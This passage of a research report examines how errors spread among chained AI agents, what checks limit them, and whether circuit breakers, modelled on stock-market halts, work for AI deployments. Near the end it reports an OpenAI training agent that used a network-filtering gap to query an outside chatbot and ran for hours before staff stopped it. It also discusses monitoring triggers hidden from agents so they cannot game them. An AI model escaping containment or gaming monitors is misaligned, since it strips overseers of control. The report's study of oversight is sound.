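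| AI Village | Yes, models often invent information | An empty file that looked like confirmation | Agents relied on the same shared files |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Partly, since one flaw was basic | Unclear, because Anthropic withheld details | The model had direct access to real websites |

Four cases are too few to show which cause is more common. In both outages, though, engineers could have removed the first fault with ordinary methods, and the links between systems largely determined how much harm it did.

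### Hindsight and selective reporting

After a failure, investigators know which fault to look for, and almost any fault then looks preventable. Suppose the insurer has a list of 500 known defects, and one of them causes a serious loss. An investigator could truthfully write that the insurer knew about the defect. But to prevent the loss, the insurer would have had to repair all 500 or guess which one mattered.

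Loose descriptions add to the problem. Every software failure comes from a known kind of fault if "a mistake in the code" counts as a kind, but every failure is also unforeseen if foreseeing it means predicting its exact circumstances. NATS used roughly the second argument to defend itself.

Evidence from before a failure is therefore especially valuable. One good example is NATS's written requirement for duplicate waypoints. Ding gives another from the Vincennes case, where government auditors' criticism of the testing of the ship's combat system relied on interviews they had finished about three months before the accident. The engineer's story of arguing for a better display is weaker evidence because it is a recollection.

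Yuan and colleagues wrote a program to find faults before they caused failures. It searches error handlers for three simple mistakes, and they ran it on nine systems. From about 36,700 handlers it produced 615 warnings, of which 121 were definite bugs, 379 were bad practices and 115 were false alarms. Developers could realistically check 615 warnings. In the four sampled systems it could analyse, the program would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures.

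Developers may leave a known fault unrepaired even when better engineering is available and takes little effort. The researchers reported 171 problems to developers, who had fixed 73 by publication and confirmed another 70 without fixing them. Some developers thought the errors were too unlikely to matter, and others were under pressure to finish new features.

Selective reporting makes it harder to judge the role of coupling. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has a broad and significant impact on customers. Most failures that its safeguards contained are therefore missing from the public record, so outsiders cannot work out how often faults spread, or whether they spread less often in loosely coupled services.

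Whoever writes the account of a failure can also influence what seems to have caused it. The US Defense Department's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times, but Ding found no mention of RCA, the company that developed the combat system. Companies that describe their own failures have a reason to call them unforeseeable, because doing so makes the company seem less to blame. Anthropic withheld details partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders cannot check whether anyone had known about the weaknesses.

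### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could reduce both problems by making the important judgements before they know what caused a failure. Companies would keep dated lists of known defects, unmet requirements and untested error handlers. Independent raters would score how complex and tightly coupled each system was. After every failure, whether contained or serious, the company would record how far and how fast it spread before investigating the cause.

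Once investigators had found the cause of a failure, other reviewers would compare it with the dated lists. Researchers could test for hindsight bias by mixing the real causes with similar faults that had done no harm, without telling the reviewers which were which. If the reviewers rated both groups equally easy to foresee, their judgement that a failure was preventable would be weak evidence that it was.

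The views predict different results. If known faults are the main problem, most serious failures should match a fault on the lists, and among companies with equally tightly coupled systems, those that repair the listed faults sooner should have fewer failures. If Perrow is right, many serious failures in complex, tightly coupled systems should match nothing on the lists, and such failures should continue as companies repair the known faults. If coupling mainly determines the size of a failure, similar faults should spread further in tightly coupled systems, whether or not they were on the lists.

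To estimate the share of preventable failures to within five percentage points, researchers would need data on about 370 serious failures, nearly eight times as many as Yuan and colleagues had. Few companies that use AI agents are likely to have that many, so companies would have to pool their records, including details they now keep private. Experiments on chains of agents can answer part of the question sooner, because researchers plant the fault themselves and can change one link at a time.

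## How errors spread between AI agents, and which changes stop them

Suppose the insurer can afford one improvement to its claims chain this year. It could buy a better model, so that its agents misread fewer dates and notice more of one another's mistakes. Or it could keep the model and change the links between agents, for instance by having a program compare each record with another source before the next agent sees it. In 2026, several research groups planted errors among AI agents and tracked what happened to the errors. Their experiments offer some evidence about which approach is better.

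### When one error becomes many

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled a false claim among agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent that has adopted the claim can pass it to any agent that reads its messages. It can also drop the claim, for example after checking a source. While only a few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

transmission × spectral radius > recovery.

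Transmission is the chance that one agent's message makes a reader adopt the claim in a given round. Recovery is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in that round. The spectral radius depends only on who reads whom. It is the factor by which the number of copies of a message would grow per round, in the long run, if every agent forwarded each copy to all its readers and then deleted its own. Among six agents who all read one another, each copy becomes five, so the radius is 5. In a one-way chain, the last agent has no readers, so the copies eventually disappear and the radius is zero.

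If transmission is 0.1 and recovery is 0.3, errors grow among six fully linked agents, because the radius is 5 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than 0.3. At first, the expected number of agents holding an error is multiplied by 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 each round, so one error becomes about 2.5 after five rounds. If the company splits the agents into two separate groups of three, the radius falls to 2. Then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is less than 0.3, and the factor is 0.9, so the error tends to die out. The number of errors still tends to shrink if one pair of agents exchanges messages across the groups, which raises the radius to about 2.4.

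Better agents could also make errors shrink. Even among six fully linked agents, doubling recovery to 0.6 or halving transmission to 0.05 would be enough. Either remedy can work in the formula, so the choice between better agents and looser coupling depends on the actual rates.

Xie and colleagues estimated these rates by giving a random codeword to a team of five agents and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout and looked for the rates that best reproduced the results.

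| Layout of five agents | Spectral radius | Fitted transmission | Fitted recovery | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent linked both ways to the other four | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Fully linked | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The recovery rates are close to zero, and the star's is exactly zero. Without recovery, an error grows in any network where messages circulate, however low the transmission rate. At the fully linked team's rates, the error would stop growing only if the radius fell below about 0.07, but the radius is at least 1 in any network where a message can return to its sender. Splitting such a team into smaller groups would therefore not make the error die out, but it would limit the damage, because an error that starts in a separate group of three can reach only three agents.

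The chain shows a different weakness in the formula. Because the chain has a radius of zero, the formula predicts that it will never amplify an error, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The formula describes whether an error keeps growing as messages repeatedly circulate, but in a chain an error can spoil the result by passing through each agent once. The formula is therefore of little use for the insurer's four agents, which mostly work in a row.

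The near-zero recovery rates also come from tests that used a meaningless codeword, which an agent had no reason to reject. An agent might question a date that falls before the customer bought the policy. Xie and colleagues regard the threshold as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

### How far a single error travels

A more realistic error spread almost as widely. Xie and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents, built with six common toolkits for multi-agent systems, and put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. With five of the toolkits, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where one agent was a reviewer. With the sixth, 89% did. This may overstate the problem, since developers train models to follow instructions, and an agent might be more sceptical of the same notice on a web page.

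How far a notice spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two of the toolkits, a manager agent directs the others. A notice that started with the manager reached every agent, but one that started with a worker had an infection rate of only 10% in one toolkit and 16% in the other. A company that can check only some messages should probably start with messages from the agent that most others rely on, which for the insurer is the intake agent.

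In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted an error at the start of arithmetic chains with three to seven stages and counted how many later stages it corrupted. The average rose from 0.93 in the shortest chains to 4.67 in the longest. This growth is largely built into the task, because each stage calculates with the previous stage's answer. A single agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked through the stages in turn, so the experiment provides little evidence about how separate agents treat one another.

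In their tests of recovery, the model always noticed when a calculation tool failed, and did the sum by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right final answer 30% of the time. It never reached the right answer when the researchers gave it a corrupted value or conflicting results from earlier work, or made it act too early. Retrying did not help with these faults, because the model repeated the calculation from the same bad input. Two other Claude models, one stronger and one weaker, showed nearly the same pattern.

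A wrong number is harder to notice than a broken tool because it looks just like a right one. When Chen and colleagues told the model the correct result of the previous stage and let it make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the harder faults. It recovered from only 8% when it could make corrections but wasn't given the correct result. The model evidently needed something reliable to compare the number with, so a company may gain very little by merely telling its agents to be careful.

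*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on the amount of text in the agents' records, though people often repeat them as if they were error rates. In the paper's comparison of task failures, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

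In the layout with the 17.2 factor, the agents never exchange messages and the system only joins their outputs at the end, so the factor does not measure how errors spread between agents. The factor also did not predict success on its own. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong about two times in three (p = 0.658).

The comparison is still useful because it covers 260 combinations of model, layout and task, and gives each layout the same computing budget. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks, teams with a central coordinator in 46.3%, and independent agents in 37.0%. The kind of task mattered much more. A central coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. It lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning game where each step depends on the one before.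 Claims handling is closer to the planning game, so the insurer might do better with one agent and no handoffs.

### Checks between stages

A company that does need several agents has to decide where to check their work. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this on four agents that turn company filings into a financial report. A researcher extracts figures, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer edits the result without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the researcher's figures across 140 questions, most by 15% to 40%.

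In one example, a researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst agent calculates a yearly increase of 8.3% from the wrong figure. The writer agent attributes the increase to disrupted supply chains, and the reviewer agent approves the reasoning as sound. The report now contains an invented trend with an explanation, and a reader has no obvious reason to check the original number.

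The main test, with all agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared three arrangements:

| Where the check takes place | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors | Quality score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After each handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The check at the end barely helped, mainly because no agent remained to correct any wrong figure it detected. Singh and Pawar put more weight on another explanation, that errors become harder to recognise as agents rework them. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's GPT-4o, judging without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. However, a simple program that compared figures with the correct values still found 67.1% of them in the final report. An end check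 that could send reports back might therefore have done far better. The insurer's equivalent would be a check that can hold a payment before it goes out.

The checks between stages compared each figure with the correct value and told the next agent about any mistake. The check right after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and adding two more raised the total only to 76.9%. One in 266 interventions was a false alarm. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without using the correct one. Singh and Pawar blame these missing figures for the lower quality score, which measured only whether a report was consistent with itself.

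The checks cut surviving errors by about 73%. To match that, a better model would have to make about 73% fewer such errors, assuming the later agents passed on the remaining ones just as often. This result is strong support for improving the links between agents. But the checks had access to the correct values, and a company that already had reliable values for everything would hardly need an agent to extract them. The insurer does have reliable sources for some values. It can compare the policy number with its customer database, and it could ask for the bank record of the purchase, which has an unambiguous date.

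Xie and colleagues tested a check that does not need a full list of right answers at the start. Their program splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks any that contradict those. It can also look up uncertain claims in a knowledge base. In a fully linked team, planted false claims reached 76% of agents without the program and between 8% and 17% with it. The fitted recovery rate was zero, so by the threshold formula errors could still grow in the protected team, but transmission was so low that few agents adopted the claim before the work ended. A version of the program that identified false claims without blocking them, as the end check on the financial reports did with errors, protected almost no runs.

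Structured handoffs use fixed fields, which might prevent some of this trouble earlier. The exact date would be kept through the whole chain, instead of being replaced by a phrase like "shortly after the policy began", and a program could easily compare it with the bank record. Each field could also point to its source in the invoice. Singh and Pawar suggest that such records alone might reduce the spread of errors, but they did not test this.

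### Agents that abandon correct answers

Passing the invoice along with the record seems a simpler remedy, because the coverage agent could then correct the intake agent's mistakes itself. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar setup in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent answered a question and sent its answer to a second agent, which also had the evidence it needed to answer alone. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the message, using five models in that role and five sets of questions and database tasks.

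The second agents could solve 2,667 items without help. After seeing the other agent's message, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1%. The error rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and task. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of the wrong answers and found that in 77 the agent had copied the wrong answer in the message. In many cases, the agent cited the correct evidence but still followed the other agent.

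Most of the obvious fixes failed. The agents copied errors just as often when the researchers labelled the message as unverified output from a tool. An instruction to put the evidence first made no difference, and reasoning step by step helped some models and hurt others. Letting the second agent answer before it saw the message didn't help either, because it changed its answer afterwards. A better model in the first role made fewer mistakes, but the second agent still copied some of the rest.

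Messages also helped with items that the second agent could not solve alone. When it had its own evidence, the help and the harm almost cancelled out. Messages lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on average, which is within the margin of error. The insurer should therefore not count on the coverage agent to correct a misread date just because it has the invoice.

A more promising design would have the intake and coverage agents each read the invoice without seeing the other's answer. An ordinary program would then compare the two dates and send the claim to the clerk if they differed. Neither agent could make the other change a correct reading, because the comparison would not involve a language model. Gong and colleagues did not test this design, but it follows from their finding that the content of the message causes the copying.

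They did come close to a direct comparison of better links with better agents. For items where the first agent was wrong, they removed the message and then also replaced the second agent with a different model:

| Task | Items | Gain from removing the message | Further gain from replacing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 92 | 10.9 points | 10.9 points |
| Questions that need several facts | 70 | 6.7 points | 24.1 points |
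| Similar questions from another collection | 16 | 1.7 points | 22.3 points |

Here the new model helped at least as much as cutting the link. But the comparison is biased in the new model's favor, because the researchers changed the model only after removing the message. If the message had stayed, the new model might have copied it too.

The researchers also knew in advance which messages were wrong. A company would need a detector to find them, and blocking a correct message does harm. On the database queries, where the first agent was wrong 61% of the time, blocking did more good than harm if at least 66% of the blocked messages were wrong. On the last set of questions, where the first agent was wrong only 13% of the time, that share had to be about 94%. As agents improve, blocking their messages becomes harder to justify unless the detector also improves.

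### Where errors start in long tasks

When researchers plant an error, they choose where it begins. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead traced the errors that agents made themselves in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. A Claude model read the full record of each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure.

In half of the runs that researchers could place on a common scale, this fault occurred within the first 18% of the run. About 42% of the faults were wrong decisions that an agent made despite having adequate information, and another 26% were invented facts or results. Only 8% were mainly failures of coordination. So most errors began inside one agent, which is an argument for better agents. But these errors usually spread. A typical one started as one agent's belief, moved to another agent in a message, and ended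 in an action.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents usually made a new plan based on the same false belief.

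Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have caught each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of them. Written limits on the task, fixed at the start, could have caught 67%, and checking the agents' beliefs against the files or web pages could have caught 43%. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan.

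These percentages are upper limits on what the controls could achieve, since nobody ran the systems with the controls in place. An independent judge might well copy the agents' answer, as the second agents did in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The labels are also uncertain, because in the 88 runs where humans had already marked the decisive mistake, the model's label was within one step of theirs only 59% of the time.

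*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in debates, where agents discuss a question over several rounds. The study compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. But agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones, so the groups differed more in how often agents recovered from mistakes than in how often they made them.

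Letting agents look up documents had by far the largest effect, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped agents from switching back and forth between answers but did not make them fail less often.

Document search gives agents a source that does not depend on any of them. It leaves the model and the messages between agents unchanged, so it is not clearly a change to either the agents or the links between them. The correct result that Chen and colleagues gave their model and the reference values in Singh and Pawar's checks were also independent of the agents. The largest improvements in these experiments came from reliable outside information, combined in the financial reports with a check placed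 early enough to use it.

### Different models, same mistakes

A company that lacks such a source can ask a second model. As the earlier calculation for redundant checkers showed, a second opinion is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and co-authors found that on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

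This limits what a comparison can catch. Suppose two models misread the same 50 of the insurer's 10,000 invoices. If they agree on the same wrong date for 60% of those, the comparison misses 30 errors. It catches the other 20, as well as every invoice that only one model misreads.

The misread date is a worse case than the average because 04/03 has only two plausible meanings, so two models that both get it wrong will almost always agree. If every model assumed the American format, adding more models would not reveal the error, but checking the bank record would.

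Mixing models has had modest results. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, single-model teams had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams, possibly because their agents had the same blind spots, but they had fewer communication failures. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-search task. Those with a central coordinator scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while those without a coordinator gained about 2 points. If a company adds a weaker model for variety, the model's mistakes may outweigh the benefit of its different perspective.

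A mixed group can also fail together because its agents copy one another, which has little to do with how similar their models are. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the second agents came from several developers, and every model adopted another agent's wrong answers in at least one task. Models that would have made different mistakes separately can therefore make the same one after a single message. To benefit from diversity, the insurer has to collect the answers before the agents see one another's work.

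Agents can also depend on the same document or piece of software. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 runs they collected from one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, which stopped the whole team. In nearly all of these cases, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Replacing the other agents with different models would not have prevented these failures.

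### What laboratory chains leave out

An experiment that plants an error in every run can measure how often errors survive, but not how often they occur. Both rates matter to the insurer. If its agents misread 2% of dates and 60% of the misreadings lead to a wrong payment, then 1.2% of payments are wrong. A model that halves the misreadings would lower that to 0.6%, and so would a check that halves the share that lead to wrong payments. Using both would lower it to 0.3%. The insurer needs its own error rates and costs to decide which to buy first.

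Many of the experiments also used small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the percentages are probably too high for a company that uses the best ones. The patterns may persist even as models improve. For example, stronger Claude models were no better at recovering from a corrupted value, though that test covered only one developer's models.

Laboratory chains differ from deployed ones in other ways. Singh and Pawar's later agents could not see the filings, whereas the companies that Reid and colleagues interviewed usually pass on the full original context. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show what happens after an irreversible payment. The experiments do not cover clerks who become less careful over several months, or companies reacting to each other, as they do in a market.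 They also provide little evidence about large networks, because most of the teams had fewer than eight agents.

To separate the effect of better agents from that of better links, researchers could run the same past claims through four versions of the insurer's chain:

| | Direct handoffs | Loosened handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | Version A | Version B |
| Better model | Version C | Version D |

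In versions B and D, which have loosened handoffs, two agents would read each invoice separately, a program would compare their records with outside sources, and any disagreement would put the payment on hold. The researchers would count wrong payments, delayed honest claims and total costs. If the better model made loosening unnecessary, C and D would have about the same number of wrong payments. If loosening helped with either model, D would have clearly fewer than C, and B fewer than A.

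Good systems rarely fail, which makes improvements hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong payments from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 claims in each version. If the fall were from 0.04% to 0.02%, they would need about 118,000. Planting errors reduces the number of claims needed, but the planted errors have to resemble real ones.

Average error rates would also miss part of the dispute, because people who want looser coupling worry mainly about the rare fault that affects everything at once. The researchers should therefore also give every agent the same faulty update, let claims arrive at their normal speed, and measure how much money each version pays out before someone stops it.

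## Whether circuit breakers work

If a bad model update makes the insurer's agents misread every ambiguous date, the loss depends on how long the payments continue. A person may take hours to notice. A circuit breaker tracks a number, such as the agents' approval rate, and slows or halts the work when that number crosses a threshold. It loosens the coupling only when something seems wrong, so the chain otherwise runs at its usual speed.

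US stock exchanges have had rules of this kind since 1988. Their record is long, but it is hard to interpret.

### Two kinds of breaker

The US rule for halting the whole stock market has four steps, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), an official review by the exchanges and their advisers:

1. Measure. The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, with its value at the previous day's close.
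2. Threshold. The rule takes effect if the index has fallen by 7%, 13% or 20%. If it closed at 3,000 the day before, these levels are 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400.
3. Pause. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day for each level and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% stops trading for the rest of the day.
4. Reopening. The exchanges collect buy and sell orders and hold an auction to find a price for each share. Normal trading then resumes.

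Software engineers use the same name for code that controls one program's calls to another. Michael Nygard, the critic of sprawling microservices, popularised the design in the book *Release It!* (2007). Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed:

1. Closed. Calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
2. Open. After too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately.
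3. Half-open. After a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. It closes if the call succeeds and opens again if the call fails.

Suppose the insurer's payment service sends transfers through a bank whose computers have become slow. Without a breaker, the service retries each request that times out, which adds traffic when the bank is least able to handle it. A breaker can be set to open after five failures in a row, so that the service stops calling the bank for a minute and queues new transfers. The service then tries one transfer and sends the rest only if that one works.

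This breaker would not catch a misread date. The bank accepts a transfer to the wrong customer like any other, so the breaker has no failures to count. To catch wrong payments, the insurer needs something closer to the market rule, which reacts to a suspicious pattern even when every trade has gone through correctly.

### Halts that came before a recovery

The best-known success of a circuit breaker is a five-second trading pause during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That day, a fund manager's program was selling $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's trade-press account of the official findings. By 2:45, orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

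At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the E-Mini. After the pause, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping. The recovery fits the idea that the pause gave other traders time to check their programs and return.

An advisory committee to the two US market regulators later judged that the pause had worked well. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that some members thought five seconds might be too short after major news. That is enough time for trading programs to reset, but not for people to read an announcement and decide what it means.

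The pause also covered only one market, and a second collapse, in individual shares and funds, began at about the same moment. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their values moments before, according to their summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but the insurer could not cancel instant transfers.

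The market-wide rule had its main test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 caused four halts in eight trading days. The figures below come from the official review.

| Date | Start of halt | After trading resumed | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Prices rose at first, then fell | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Prices recovered somewhat, then fell | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Prices started lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12% |
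| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Prices fell further, then rallied | 5.2% |

On three of the four days the market closed below the level at which it had halted, but it never reached the second threshold, a 13% fall. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. The MWCB Working Group considered preventing such early halts but decided against it. It concluded that the rule had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm.

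The reviewers were not neutral, since they were the exchanges that operate the rule, their industry's self-regulator and several large trading and investment firms. The World Federation of Exchanges, also an industry body, studied the same halts separately. According to Markets Media, it found that on average returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

### Halts that broke a useful link

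After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for any share or fund whose price moves too fast. These pauses made some of the disruption worse during heavy selling on the morning of 24 August 2015. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day.

Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, traders could not value some funds reliably because many of the shares inside them had not started trading or had stopped. They also risked buying a fund and then being unable to sell the shares. Many held back, and fund prices fell much further than share prices. One large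 fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

Each halt made sense for its own share or fund, but together the halts cut the links that normally keep related prices consistent. The insurer could make the same mistake by putting a separate breaker on each agent. If a storm produces an unusual number of fraud flags and a breaker pauses the fraud agent, the payment agent may carry on without any fraud check. A breaker that pauses a checking agent should therefore also pause whatever depends on the check.

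### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also bring on the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they cannot sell during it, and their sales push the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. On 7 January, trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

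The small gap between China's thresholds probably mattered. After a fall of 5%, an investor who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. In the US, the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. The US had a similar experience with narrow thresholds on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% in the Dow Jones index halted trading for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the fall reached about 7% and the market closed for the day. The MWCB Working Group cited past trouble with low triggers when it rejected a threshold of 5%.

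Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explain how the effect can arise without any panic, in a model called *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors in the model disagree about how well shares will do, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford.
2. A halt would prevent the optimists from selling if bad news arrived, and their debts could then ruin them.
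3. The optimists therefore sell shares and repay their loans as the threshold approaches.
4. The pessimists have to take over those shares, and will do so only at a price that seems reasonable to them. The price falls towards that level, and so towards the threshold.

In this model, the rule makes share prices lower and more volatile, and it raises the chance of reaching the threshold that triggers a halt. It increases volatility more when the pessimists own only a small part of the market's wealth, because they then hardly affect the price in normal trading but determine it when a halt is close.

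The model is a good argument that halts do some harm, but it cannot show that the harm exceeds the benefit, because its investors always know what they are doing. In the Flash Crash, a pause may have helped because traders and their programs could not tell whether the prices were real.

Evidence from actual halts is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges found signs that traders tend to trade less aggressively, which does not fit well with a strong magnet effect. In China, other events could explain much of the selling. The central bank had set a lower value for the currency on 7 January, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

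### The missing comparison

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same day without it. A breaker acts only after an extreme fall, and extreme falls often slow down or partly reverse on their own. The E-Mini might have recovered at 2:45 without a pause, because low prices attract buyers. In March 2020 the US central bank cut interest rates and supported lending between the halts, so it is even harder to tell what calmed the market.

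The same problem weakens the case against China's rule. The closest comparison is 26 January 2016, after the regulator had suspended the rule, when the same index fell by about 6%, short of the 7% it had fallen on both days with a halt. That is what one would expect if the rule had pulled prices down, but one day with different news is weak evidence.

The episodes still show some things that don't depend on a comparison. US exchanges can stop and restart trading across the whole stock market within seconds of the planned time, as they did four times in 2020. Uncoordinated halts can cause prices that should move together to diverge. When thresholds are close together, the market can reach one after the other within minutes, so that a rule meant to pause trading closes the market instead. Designers of AI systems can use these facts even if economists never settle how much a halt calms traders.

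### Halts for AI agents

In the agent markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a circuit breaker could react to a sudden rise in transactions between agents, to one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources, or to agents creating new tools faster than normal. The response would come in tiers. Mild measures would raise the cost of transactions or limit the number of requests from particular fast-moving agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity.

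Stock exchanges resume trading a fixed time after a halt, but these markets would return to full activity only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. That makes sense for software faults, since a bad model update would still be in place after a 15-minute pause. But a halt could then last for hours, as the first repair did in the Amazon outage.

Halting an agent may not halt its work, because it may have passed tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to keep track of every delegated task so that a halt stops them all. They also ask for a safe way to resume when a halt proves unnecessary. Suppose the insurer pauses its payment agent and a clerk pays the most urgent claims by hand. When the agent restarts, it needs a record of the claims the clerk has paid, or it will pay them again.

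Reid and colleagues discuss monitoring across a population of agents, with triggers that the participants do not know. Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold details of the monitoring from agents so that they cannot game it. Secrecy might reduce the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act just before an unknown threshold. But agents could estimate the threshold from past halts, and people who fear an unknown rule may withdraw even sooner. Honest companies would also find it harder to prepare for a halt, whereas stock exchanges publish their thresholds and regularly test halts with the firms that trade on them.

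The magnet effect is mainly a danger when agents work for different owners. The insurer's four agents gain nothing by hurrying to finish before a pause, unless their training has rewarded speed too strongly. But suppose brokers use their own agents to file claims, and know that the insurer stops paying once the day's total reaches $20,000. Each broker then has a reason to file early, so the total reaches the limit sooner. Paying the day's claims in random order would remove this incentive.

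OpenAI has built a circuit breaker for its own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains and monitors models from training to public release. The company's central stopping system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of the system, the 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

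Those earlier stages can take much longer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training used a gap in network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

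If the insurer's chain had the same delays and made a wrong payment every ten seconds, it would make about 970 wrong payments before stopping. If the employee had ordered a stop when acknowledging the alert, and the stop had taken 35 seconds to complete, the number would be about 94. An instant stop would prevent only three or four more, so the insurer would then gain more from faster detection.

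A company can also make stopping the default, so that a slow decision does less harm. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026, a run stops unless staff clear a warning within 30 minutes (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The September incident is a reminder that an automatic stop can itself fail, as Perrow would have expected, so companies need to test it regularly under realistic conditions.

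### A number to measure

Stock exchanges can base their circuit-breaker rule on a price index that summarises the whole market and is visible to everyone. Even so, the MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently, because a fault in this one number could disrupt the rule.

An AI deployment rarely has an equally informative number. The insurer might count payments, but a storm would produce many honest claims and trip the breaker, and a bad model update could make many payments wrong without changing the total much.

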